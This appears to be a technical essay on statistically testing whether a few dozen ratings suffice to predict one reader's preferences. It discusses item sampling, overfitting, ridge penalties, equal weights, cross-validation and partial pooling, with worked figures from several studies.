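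Attarian and colleagues therefore held out whole photographs while keeping the training set about the same size. Accuracy was lower on new photographs than on new triplets of familiar photographs, so the 90.3% overstates how well the model would do on a bird it had no data about. But the models still worked on new photographs and ranked in the same order, with the full table first. The full table should have lost its lead if it had only stored similarities between familiar photographs.

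The result is encouraging for the second test but doesn't address the third. The study had thirteen photographs of each species and chose which to hold out at random, so nearly every held-out photograph would have shown a species that was also in the training data. Holding out all the sparrows would have been a harder test. The study also had thousands of times more judgements than the few dozen that optimists think are enough.

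### Items are a sample too

The analyst wants to know how well the model would do on all the summaries the reader might come across, but can test it on only a few new ones. Those few are a sample of summaries, just as the raters are a sample of possible raters.

Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised psychologists for overlooking that the words in an experiment are a sample, just as the people are. Suppose a researcher finds that people remember twenty nouns better than twenty verbs. If she treats only the people as a sample, her statistics show that other people would probably also remember these nouns better than these verbs. They don't show that nouns in general are easier to remember than verbs, because a few of her twenty nouns might be unusually memorable.

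The error can be large. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often the usual tests found one. In extreme cases, the tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. Nearly four decades after Clark's paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found that psychologists still seldom took the sampling of items into account. Judd, Westfall and Kenny think many failures to replicate psychological findings come from this mistake (*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, 2017).

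Their remedy is a mixed model, which estimates how much results vary between people and between items. For a test of a preference model, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model correctly predicts rater $i$'s pick in comparison $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average accuracy, $r_i$ is how much easier or harder rater $i$ is to predict than average, $c_j$ is the same for comparison $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains. If $n$ raters all judge the same $m$ comparisons, the standard error of the average accuracy, which is the typical distance between the measured figure and the true one, is

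$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}}$$

Here $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the three terms. Adding raters shrinks the second and third parts but not the first, so no number of raters can make up for too few comparisons.

### How precise a test is

If a model predicts 14 of one person's 20 held-out choices, its accuracy is 70% and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20} \approx 0.10$, or 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. Pooling 150 raters gives 3,000 choices, which lowers the standard error to 0.8 points if the answers are independent.

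The judgments are not independent if all 150 people judge the same 20 pairs, because some pairs are easy to predict for nearly everybody and others are close calls. If accuracy varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points, and we ignore differences between raters, the standard error is 3.4 points, four times as large as it would be if the judgments were independent. The table shows how the standard error changes with the design.

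| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 rater, 20 pairs | 10.2 |
| 150 raters, the same 20 pairs, assuming independent answers | 0.8 |
| 150 raters, the same 20 pairs, allowing for the spread between pairs | 3.4 |
| 1,500 raters, the same 20 pairs | 3.4 |
| 150 raters, the same 80 pairs | 1.7 |
| 150 raters, 20 different pairs each | 0.8 |

Recruiting ten times as many raters barely improves precision, whereas giving each rater different pairs restores full precision with no extra judgements. Even the last row overstates the precision if the pairs reuse the same items. Iordan and colleagues' 45 pairs came from only ten animals, so one odd animal would affect nine pairs.

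The usual range for a measured accuracy extends about two standard errors on either side of it. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this method is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test data, also do badly. If a model gets ten out of ten right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the range is only 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 72% to 100%.

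A small held-out set limits what an analyst can conclude about one person. If a reader makes forty picks and the analyst holds out ten, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A few dozen ratings might be enough to estimate someone's weights, but they are too few to show that the estimate is accurate for that person. With so few ratings per person, researchers can show only that a method works on average across many people.

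Comparing two models on the same picks is somewhat easier, because both tend to get the same hard pairs wrong. Only the picks on which the models disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on ten of forty test picks, and one is right on seven of those and the other on the remaining three, the first model's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 8 points.

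Adding items helps only if they are well chosen. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that advice to use dozens or hundreds of items tends to assume that any set of items is a random or representative sample. It recommends choosing items so that an effect can arise only for the reason the researchers have in mind. A thousand summaries from one writer would give a small standard error but little evidence about other writers. If that writer's longer summaries always keep more figures, the sample also couldn't separate the effect of figures from the effect of length.

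### A small test plan

The following plan would test whether forty picks are enough to predict a reader's judgements of summaries she hasn't rated. It needs 60 raters, 120 articles and 6,600 judgements.

1. **Items.** The analyst collects thirty articles on each of four topics, such as politics, business, health and sport, and gets four summaries of each article from different writers. Some summaries should be short but keep many figures, so that the two features don't always rise together. She removes near-duplicates, including the same agency report under two headlines.
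2. **Training picks.** Each rater has one topic set aside as new, and each topic is new for fifteen of the raters. The rater makes forty training picks on twenty articles from the other three topics. For each article, she compares the first summary with the second and the third with the fourth.
3. **Test picks.** She makes sixty more picks, shuffled among the training ones. Twenty are new comparisons of summaries from her training articles, one per article. Twenty are on new articles from the familiar topics, and twenty are on articles from the new topic. For these last two tests each article has one fixed pair, so the 1,200 answers in each test cover 120 pairs.
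4. **Repeats.** On another day she repeats ten of her test picks, which gives an estimate of the agreement ceiling.
5. **Fitting.** The analyst writes down the features, the rule for choosing $\lambda$ and the comparisons she will make before she looks at any test picks. She then fits the weights to each rater's forty training picks. Anything she estimates from other raters, including $\lambda$ and a group-average model for comparison, must leave out the articles in this rater's test. For the new-topic test, it must leave out the whole topic.
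6. **New raters.** She fits one set of weights to 45 raters' picks on half of the articles and predicts the other fifteen raters' picks on the other half. She repeats this until every rater has been in the test group once.
7. **Item scores.** She fits item scores to the same forty picks. For a rater who never errs, they should be right about 67% of the time on new comparisons of old summaries and 50% of the time on new articles and the new topic.
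8. **Precision.** She reports each test separately, with standard errors from a mixed model. If accuracy is around 70% and varies by 15 points between pairs and 10 points between raters, the standard error for new articles is about 2.2 points, and the same for the new topic.

With this precision, a difference of ten points between two of the tests would be clear, but three points could be chance. Optimists would expect similar accuracy on all three of a rater's tests. Sceptics would expect accuracy to drop mainly on the new topic, especially if figures and length are related differently in sports reports.

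If a second team repeated the study with new raters but the same 120 articles, any peculiarity of those articles would affect the second result too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing a new, comparable sample of items as well, and often a larger one.

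## How many weights a small sample can support

An analyst with forty of the reader's picks has to decide how many weights to fit to them. A model with only two weights, one for figures and one for causes, may leave out something the reader cares about. A model with a weight for each of an embedding's 4,096 numbers can represent almost any set of priorities, but it can just as easily fit chance patterns in those forty picks. When each person gives only ten to fifty ratings, fitting chance patterns is often the bigger problem.

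### How easily a model fits random answers

If a reader tosses a coin for every pick, her answers reflect no priorities, but a flexible enough model can still reproduce all of them. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens.

Take a model with two weights. Every possible pair of weights is a point on a flat map, and each comparison draws a straight line through the map's centre. Weights on one side of the line favour summary $a$, and weights on the other side favour $b$. Twenty comparisons cut the map into 40 wedges, and all the weights in a wedge predict the same twenty answers. The model can therefore reproduce only 40 of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. With a third weight the lines become planes, and twenty planes cut the space into 382 regions. For $T$ comparisons and $n$ weights, the number of regions is

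$$C(T, n) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{T-1}{k}$$

Dividing this by $2^T$ gives the chance that some set of weights fits the coin tosses perfectly.

| Random picks | 5 weights | 10 weights | 20 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | under 0.0001% | 0.05% | 50% | 100% |

The chance is exactly one half when there are twice as many picks as weights. For larger samples, the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the approximation

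$$\frac{C(T,n)}{2^T} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \text{erf}\left(n\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{T}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}}\right)\right]$$

where erf is a standard function based on the bell curve. With forty picks, the chance climbs from about 3% at 14 weights to about 97% at 26.

The count applies to models without an intercept, which suit comparisons because swapping the two summaries should reverse the prediction. It also requires the comparisons to be in general position, meaning that no comparison's features are a linear combination of those of fewer than $n$ others. If the reader compares $a$ with $b$, $b$ with $c$, and $a$ with $c$, the third difference in features is the sum of the first two. No number of weights can then fit the answers of a reader who prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$.

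A perfect fit with 4,096 weights is no evidence that the model has found anything, because that many weights would fit twenty coin tosses too. A perfect fit with ten weights is weak evidence. It always occurs for a reader whose judgments follow ten weights exactly, but it also occurs half the time for coin tosses, so it favours real priorities over chance by only two to one. With five weights, a perfect fit would favour them by about a hundred to one.

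*Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern recognition website 37steps, objects that Cover's reasoning treats all possible sets of answers as equally likely, which they never are in practice. This is a good reason not to use Cover's count to predict accuracy on new items, but random answers are still the right baseline for judging how impressive a perfect fit is.

The same caution applies to imperfect fits. If an analyst fits ten weights to forty coin tosses by least squares, the model will reproduce roughly 72% of them on average but predict new tosses correctly only half the time.

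### The shuffled-answer check

Real comparisons often reuse items, and real features are correlated, so Cover's figures may not apply exactly. The analyst can instead measure how well the model fits random answers by keeping the reader's comparisons, replacing her answers with coin tosses, and repeating the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of $\lambda$. Doing this a thousand times, with new coin tosses each time, gives the range of training and held-out accuracies to expect by chance. If training accuracy on the real answers is no higher than in most of the random runs, it is not evidence that the model has learned the reader's preferences. Held-out accuracy on the random answers should average 50%, and a higher average means that information is leaking from the test data into the fitting.

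*Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2019) applied a version of this check to 64 pictures of unfamiliar objects. People had arranged the pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and a standard technique turned their arrangements into a position for each picture in a four-dimensional space. The researchers then tried to predict each position from the 2,048 numbers that an image classifier produced for the picture, which takes about 8,200 weights. They made 1,000 altered copies of each picture for training, but kept all copies of a picture on the same side of the split between training and test data.

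As a control, the model was trained again with the positions shuffled among the pictures. The training figures below are calculated from the reported test results and overfitting ratios.

| Share of variance explained | True positions | Shuffled positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures used for training | 98% | 98% |
| New pictures | 37% | −18% |

A negative share means the model did worse than always guessing the centre of the space. The model fitted meaningless positions just as well as real ones, and the difference appeared only when it was tested on new pictures.

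Analysts usually summarize overfitting as the ratio of held-out error to training error, which depends heavily on how they measure error. For the true positions, one model's mean squared error was 36.5 times as large on new pictures as on training pictures, while its average distance from the right position was only 6.4 times as large. The share of variance it explained was 2.7 times as large on training pictures as on new ones. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

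The shuffled check can also expose mistakes in the analysis. In an earlier version of the study, *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018) reported an error on new pictures of 0.18 for the true four-dimensional positions, 0.25 for the shuffled ones and 0.46 for always guessing the centre. Shuffled positions should not be predictable, yet their error was well below that of guessing the centre. Bechberger and Kypridemou suggested that some structure might have survived the shuffling, but an arithmetic mistake is likelier. The figures would make sense if the analysis averaged the model's squared errors over the four dimensions but summed the baseline's. Correcting for this puts the squared errors at 60% of the baseline's for the true positions and 116% for the shuffled ones. The later chapter, which its authors call a corrected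 version, gives 62% and 118%.

Passing the check doesn't rule out every problem. Peterson and colleagues ran a version of it with scrambled features, and their similarity model passed. But the scrambling also destroyed the information about which photographs were in each pair, so the check couldn't show whether the model was learning about particular photographs. They tested this separately by using each photograph for either training or testing, but not both.

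| Photographs | Unweighted embeddings | Weighted, new pairs of familiar photographs | Weighted, new photographs | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Cars | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Fruit | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |

On average, fitting the weights added 31 percentage points on new pairs of familiar photographs but only 12 on new photographs. Some of the difference may come from the smaller training set, since holding out photographs discards many pairs. The weights still improved predictions for new photographs in all six sets. The analyst needs both the test on new photographs and the shuffled test, because a model can pass either one and fail the other.

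### Why each extra weight adds error

Every weight the analyst estimates picks up some of the randomness in the reader's answers. The arithmetic is simplest if the reader scores summaries out of ten instead of choosing between them. Suppose her scores are a weighted sum of $n$ features plus random variation with variance $\sigma^2$, and the analyst fits the $n$ weights to $T$ scores by least squares. If the features follow bell curves, the expected squared errors are

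$$\text{training} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right), \qquad \text{new items} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{T - n - 1}\right)$$

The second formula holds only when there are at least two more scores than weights. In the table, $\sigma^2$ is 1, so a model with the true weights would have an error of 1 on both kinds of summary.

| Weights fitted to 40 scores | Error on rated summaries | Error on new summaries |
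|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 4.33 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 39 |

The fit to the rated summaries improves steadily as the predictions for new ones get worse. Collecting eighty scores instead of forty would reduce the ten-weight model's error from 1.34 to 1.14. A pick contains less information than a score because it shows only which summary the reader preferred, not by how much, so a model fitted to picks needs more of them to reach the same accuracy.

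More data seems to have made a large difference in studies like Bechberger and Kühnberger's. They used 64 pictures of objects and compare their 37% with an earlier project by Sanders and Nosofsky, which used 360 pictures of rocks and explained 81% of the variance in the positions of new pictures. Sanders and Nosofsky also retrained the network that produced the features, which may explain some of the difference.

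The formulas assume that the model includes every feature the reader cares about. Leaving out a feature that matters adds error that more scores can't remove. With forty scores, though, it may be better to leave out a feature that matters only a little, because estimating its weight can add more error than ignoring it.

### What a ridge penalty changes

The analyst can keep all the features instead of dropping some, and shrink their weights with a ridge penalty. This biases the estimates, meaning they are wrong on average, but makes them vary less from one sample of ratings to the next.

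Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Least squares then estimates each weight with a variance of $\sigma^2/T$. Adding $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors multiplies every estimate by $s = T/(T + \lambda)$, and the expected squared error of a weight whose true value is $w$ becomes

$$(1 - s)^2 w^2 + s^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

The first term comes from bias and the second from variance. If the reader gives forty scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and $\lambda$ is 25, $s$ is about 0.62.

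| True weight | Expected squared error without a penalty | With $\lambda = 25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The penalty improves the estimated weights of features the reader hardly cares about but worsens the estimate for the one she cares about most. The best $\lambda$ for a single weight $w$ is $\sigma^2/w^2$, but the analyst doesn't know $w$ and normally uses one $\lambda$ for all the weights. A shared $\lambda$ works well if the reader cares a little about many features, but badly if she cares a great deal about one. The analyst can shrink the weights towards other people's average instead of zero.

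With a penalty, the number of weights in the model overstates how flexible it is. A better measure is the effective number of weights,

$$n_{eff} = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda}$$

where $s_j$ measures how much the rated items vary along the $j$-th principal component of their features. A direction counts almost fully if the items vary a lot along it and hardly at all if they don't. With ten uncorrelated features, forty scores and $\lambda = 25$, the effective number is about 6. With 4,096 features it can't exceed 40, because forty items can vary in at most forty independent directions.

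The same limit shows what a ridge model with 4,096 weights learns from forty picks. Its weights are always a combination of the forty difference vectors, $\hat{w} = \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$, so its utility difference for a new pair is

$$\hat{w} \cdot d_{new} = \sum_{t=1}^{40} \alpha_t \, (d_t \cdot d_{new})$$

The model predicts from the reader's past picks, and each pick counts for more if the new pair differs in the same ways as the old one. When a new pair differs in ways that none of the forty pairs did, every pick counts for almost nothing and the model predicts close to one half. This fits the sceptics' description of such models quite well, although optimists would add that forty varied pairs may differ in most of the ways that matter.

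### Equal weights

The analyst could also avoid fitting weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a model that predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 psychology graduate students from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. With weights fitted to half of the students and then cross-validated, the predictions correlated at 0.38 with the professors' ratings. Putting these three predictors on the same scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48.

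With so few students, a difference of 0.10 could be chance. But Dawes also cites simulations and mathematical work by others, and concludes that an analyst should have 15 or 20 observations per predictor for fitted weights to do better than equal ones on new cases. By that rule, fitting weights for ten named dimensions would require 150 to 200 ratings from each person. The rule is for least squares without a penalty, so a ridge model might need fewer.

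Equal weights do well because predictions often depend less on the exact weights than one might expect. The reader's true weights on figures, causes and tone are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows how often equal weightings would favour the same summary as her true weights, if the features vary equally and independently.

| Equal weights on | Agreement with her true weights |
|---|---|
| Figures and causes | 93% |
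| Figures, causes and tone | 82% |
| Figures, causes, tone and seven features she ignores | 65% |
| Figures and causes, with the sign of causes reversed | 56% |

As Dawes himself points out, equal weights therefore work only if someone has already chosen the right features and knows whether each one raises or lowers the score. He thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it, so they should choose the features and let a formula add them up.

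Both conditions can fail for semantic priorities. Almost everyone wants a summary's figures to be right, but some people seek out violent films and others avoid them, so no single sign for violence suits everybody. Nobody knows in advance whether a given coordinate of an embedding should count for or against an example. Equal weights do suit a short list of named qualities that everyone likes, and there they are hard to beat. If weights fitted to a reader's forty picks don't predict that reader's choices among new summaries any better than equal weights do, the analyst has no evidence that the fitted weights reflect anything personal.

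### MeLU on new users

Recommender systems face the same problem whenever somebody new signs up. MeLU, a 2019 system, trains a neural network on many users to find a starting point from which it can adapt quickly, then adjusts the network to each new user's few ratings. *UNISON* (Kirshenboim, Shkuri and colleagues, 2026) tested MeLU on 723 new users. After adapting, its average loss was 0.78 on the ratings it had adapted to and 1.29 on the same users' other ratings.

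Kirshenboim and colleagues call this substantial overfitting, but the gap probably has a second cause. The ratings used for adapting covered only items that had appeared in training, while the others included new items, which may account for some of the extra loss. Any fitted model also does somewhat worse on new ratings than on those it was fitted to, so the gap doesn't show that adapting less would have been better.

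In a second, more direct comparison, the researchers replaced MeLU's usual description of each film or book with an embedding of 3,584 numbers from a language model, then reduced it to its top 48 principal components. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings when both the user and the item were new.

| Model | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| MeLU, usual description | 0.29 | 0.11 |
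| MeLU, 3,584 numbers | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| MeLU, 48 components | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| UNISON, 48 learned numbers | 0.32 | 0.47 |

MeLU did better with the 48 components than with the full 3,584-number embedding, even though the components contain no information that the embedding lacks. This is good evidence that too many inputs can ruin a model that has only a few ratings to adapt to. However, MeLU adapts differently from a ridge regression, and one with a well-chosen penalty might have done better with the full embedding.

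The researchers' own system, UNISON, uses a network shared by all users to compress each embedding into 48 numbers, then fits only 48 weights and an intercept for each new user. Removing the shared network lowered the correlation from 0.46 to 0.15 for books, but only from 0.32 to 0.30 for films. Many people's ratings can thus help decide which few features to use, leaving less to determine from each person's own ratings.

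UNISON has 49 personal parameters to fit for each user, but it did best with about forty ratings per user to learn from. Kirshenboim and colleagues' proof that the fitting has a single best solution requires at least 49 ratings. The system improves the weights in small steps and stops after about 150, which limits how closely the weights can fit the forty ratings, much as a penalty would.

### Large models that did not get worse

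In the bird study by Attarian and colleagues, accuracy on held-out triplets didn't fall even when the model had nearly 185 weights per training triplet, which seems to contradict this. A reader with forty picks and 4,096 features has about 102 weights per pick, so by that ratio her model should be safer.

But a model can avoid getting worse without learning much. When there are more weights than ratings, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the features are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, the expected error of that choice on new items is

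$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{T}{n - T - 1}\right) + \lVert w \rVert^2 \left(1 - \frac{T}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the error from randomness in the ratings, and the second is the error from priorities the model has failed to learn. With forty ratings and 4,096 weights, the first term is only 1% above its minimum, far below the error's peak, which occurs when there are about as many weights as ratings. But the second term shows that the model has missed 99% of what the person cares about. A model can do better with real embeddings, because much of their variation lies along a few directions. If the person's priorities lie along the same directions, the model can learn a good deal from forty ratings.

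Attarian and colleagues' models clearly did learn, and early stopping may explain part of their success. Fitting usually proceeds in many small steps, and the directions along which the items vary most take the fewest steps to learn. In a least-squares fit that starts from zero, the share of direction $j$ learned after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ is $1 - (1 - \eta s_j)^t$. For a suitable number of steps, this works much like the ridge model's share, $s_j/(s_j + \lambda)$. Attarian and colleagues used very small steps for their largest model and stopped once training accuracy had levelled off, a rule they describe as weak protection against overfitting. Training accuracy still rose above held-out accuracy in the biggest models, so they did overfit somewhat.

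The number of judgements probably matters more than the ratio of weights to judgements. About 90,000 triplet judgements can determine dozens of important directions accurately, and a penalty or early stopping can limit the harm from the thousands of unimportant ones. Forty judgements are too few to determine dozens of directions at any ratio. Using the same 208 photographs in training and test triplets may also have helped.

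One result from Peterson and colleagues is weak evidence about new kinds of item, although it seems to offer cleaner support for large models. They fitted their 4,096 weights to five sets of photographs, tested them on the sixth, and report that the model explained between 53% and 63% of the variance. The 63% is for fruit, but a model trained on fruit itself explained only 53%, and the reliability of the fruit ratings was 57%. The lowest figure is for animals, although animals were the easiest set to predict both with unweighted embeddings and with weights fitted to animals themselves. This pattern would make sense if the figures measured performance on the five sets used for fitting instead of the one left out.

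Another of their experiments is more convincing. They sorted 120 new photographs from each set into groups, using either the weighted or the unweighted embeddings, and had 40 people learn each grouping. People learned the weighted groupings more easily. Thousands of weights can therefore carry over to new items of a familiar kind, at least when they are fitted to 7,140 pairs with ten ratings each.

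### Choosing the penalty without using the test data

An analyst who tries several values of $\lambda$ and reports the best held-out score has used the test data to choose the model, so the score is too high. If she tries fourteen models on the same forty held-out picks and all of them guess independently, the best will get about 63% right on average. Fourteen values of $\lambda$ usually produce similar predictions, which makes the bias smaller, but trying different sets of features can make it nearly as large as in the guessing example.

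Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, point out that the choice of settings can itself overfit, since a $\lambda$ that does best on a small sample may do so by chance. They found that the effects of such overfitting are often as large as the differences in performance between competing learning methods, so a researcher could make a favourite method win just by tuning it more thoroughly than its rivals.

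Bechberger and Kühnberger tried fourteen strengths of a lasso penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, and reported the strength that did best on the test pictures. The penalty raised the variance explained from 37% to 42% and lowered the ratio of squared errors from 36.5 to 20.9. Some of the five-point gain may come from choosing the strength on the test pictures. The 37% doesn't have this problem because it came from a model with no penalty to tune.

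Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by repeating the choice of $\lambda$ inside each training set. With forty picks, it works as follows:

1. The analyst divides the picks into five groups of eight and sets one group aside as the test.
2. She divides the other 32 picks into four groups of eight. For each value of $\lambda$, she fits the model to three of these groups and tests it on the fourth, rotating until each has served once.
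3. She refits the model to all 32 picks with the $\lambda$ that did best, and predicts the eight picks she set aside.
4. She repeats this with each of the five groups as the test, and averages the results.

With fourteen values of $\lambda$, this takes 285 fits, which a computer can finish in seconds for a model of this size. Each pick is predicted by a model whose weights and $\lambda$ were chosen without using that pick. The five rounds may end up with different values of $\lambda$, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of $\lambda$. If picks share summaries, no summary can appear on both sides of a division, whether outer or inner. Otherwise the inner divisions will lead to a $\lambda$ that suits summaries the model has already seen.

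Nesting makes the score fair, but the choice of $\lambda$ is still unreliable, because an accuracy measured on 32 picks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, far more than the difference in accuracy between neighbouring values of $\lambda$. It is usually better to choose one $\lambda$ for everybody, using other people's ratings. Kirshenboim and colleagues tuned UNISON's settings this way, using only users and items they had set aside for the purpose. An analyst with sixty raters could choose $\lambda$ on 48 of them, test it on the other twelve, and repeat with a different twelve each time. All of each rater's training picks could then be used to estimate her weights.

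## Whether personal weights beat the group average

A group-average model uses other raters' answers to estimate what a typical reader cares about, so it can predict a new reader's picks before she has rated anything. Her own ratings are worth collecting only if they improve those predictions. This is a harder test than beating chance, and several methods designed for personalisation have failed it.

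### Partial pooling

Suppose the analyst has estimated the reader's weight on figures from her picks alone and got $b$, while the average weight among readers is $m$. Partial pooling moves the estimate part of the way from $m$ to $b$:

$$\hat{w} = m + \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}\,(b - m)$$

Here $t$ is the standard deviation of people's true weights, and $s$ is the standard error of this reader's own estimate. If people hardly differ, $t$ is small and the result stays close to the group average. If she has made thousands of picks, $s$ is small and the result is close to $b$. This is the best possible compromise when both people's weights and the errors in estimating them are normally distributed.

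Suppose the average weight is 0.8, the estimate from her picks alone is 1.6, and $s$ is 0.5. With a spread of 0.42, her own estimate counts for 41% and the pooled weight is 1.13. With a spread of 0.22, it counts for 16% and the pooled weight is 0.93. The table shows the expected squared error of each way of estimating her weight.

| Spread between people | Group average | Her picks alone | Partial pooling |
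|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

In both rows, her picks alone do worse than the group average alone, but combining the two does better than either. The share given to her own estimate is also the share of the group average's error that her picks remove, which is 41% in one row and 16% in the other.

For a feature that varies across comparisons with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of one person's estimated weight is at best about $2/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ picks, or 0.5 after sixteen. An estimate from that person's picks alone would need about 23 picks to be as accurate as the group average if the spread of weights across people is 0.42, and about 83 if it is 0.22. Estimating several weights at once takes more picks. A few dozen picks may therefore be enough for the features on which people differ most, but not for the rest.

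The analyst has to estimate $t$, the true spread of weights across people, from other raters. The standard deviation of those raters' separately estimated weights is too large because it includes estimation error. If it is 0.65 and the typical standard error is 0.5, $t$ is about $\sqrt{0.65^2 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.42$. In the logistic model, partial pooling is a ridge penalty that pulls each weight towards the group's weight instead of towards zero, with $\lambda = 1/t^2$. So $\lambda$ is about 6 when $t$ is 0.42 and about 21 when $t$ is 0.22.

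### When a personal weight changes a prediction

Predictions often depend little on the exact weights. This is why equal weights can do so well, and it also limits how much personal weights can add. Suppose the group's weights on figures and causes are both 0.8. One reader's true weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and another's are 1.2 and −0.8, so the second reader dislikes explanations of causes. If the two features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, an analyst who learned each reader's weights perfectly would gain the following.

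| True weights on figures and causes | Picks on which the group's weights predict a different winner | Gain in accuracy from knowing the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 6% | about 0.6 points |
| 1.2 and −0.8 | 44% | about 19 points |

The first reader cares 50% more about figures than the group does, but this matters only when a choice is close, and she makes those choices almost at random. Personal weights help mainly when people disagree about whether a feature is good or bad.

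### A test with one formatting preference

Movva and colleagues, who found that some preferences reverse from one feedback dataset to another, also looked for features on which individual raters disagree. Using the Community Alignment data, they estimated how much the weight on each feature varies between raters. The two spreads used above are theirs. Writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists had the largest spread, 0.42. The next largest was 0.22, for answering a request for draft text in prose instead of an outline or a template. Paragraphs were the least popular feature overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred them.

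To test whether this helps prediction, the researchers fitted a group model to the less active half of the raters. For each of the more active raters, they started with the group's weight on paragraphs and used partial pooling to adjust it to between one and sixteen of that person's conversations. They then tested the result on the person's remaining conversations. The test therefore used raters who were new to the group model, new conversations, and choices made by people.

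Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing scores 0.5. Adjusting the one weight raised the AUC more as the number of conversations grew, but by only 1.1% at sixteen. When there were few conversations, picking those whose replies differed most in formatting gave larger gains.

The improvement is statistically reliable but small, as expected if about four in five raters already agree with the group about whether paragraphs are good. Personalizing the other weights, which the researchers left unchanged, might add more. They left them unchanged partly because adapting to someone's politics could put her in an echo chamber, while adapting to her taste in formatting carries little risk. But the other features also varied less between raters, so personalizing each one would add less.

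### Reward features

Other people's ratings can also show which features matter, as they do in UNISON, the system for recommending films and books. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, apply the idea to reward models. Person $h$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

$$r_h(x, y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

where $\phi$ is a set of features computed by a language model that everyone shares. During training, the researchers fit $\phi$ and the weights of all the training raters together. When somebody new arrives, they freeze $\phi$ and fit only her $w_h$, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

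They also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can lie from its average loss over all people and prompts. With $R$ raters who each judge $n$ comparisons, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is with probability $1 - \delta$ no larger than

$$\frac{1}{3R}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,R\left(\frac{V_{within}}{n} + V_{between}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

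$V_{within}$ is how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same rater, and $V_{between}$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the part of the bound that comes from $V_{within}$. If $V_{within}$ is 0.04, $V_{between}$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, sixty raters making forty comparisons each give a bound of 0.063, and unlimited comparisons from the same raters would lower it only to 0.061. With 2,400 raters making one comparison each, the total number of comparisons is the same but the bound is 0.013.

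A developer needs enough picks from each rater to show what she consistently likes, and beyond that should look for more raters. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should go to as many raters as possible, but this can't be taken literally for their own model, because the bound above is for a single model chosen in advance. With one pick per rater, each rater's weights could explain her only pick whatever the features were, so the model couldn't learn the features from the picks.

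The main experiments used simulated raters. The researchers defined thirteen properties of a reply, such as its length, the number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property and always chose accordingly. The model wasn't told the thirteen properties and had to learn its own features. Given ten example choices from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices on a separate test set. It adapted well with thirty examples, and adding more helped only slightly.

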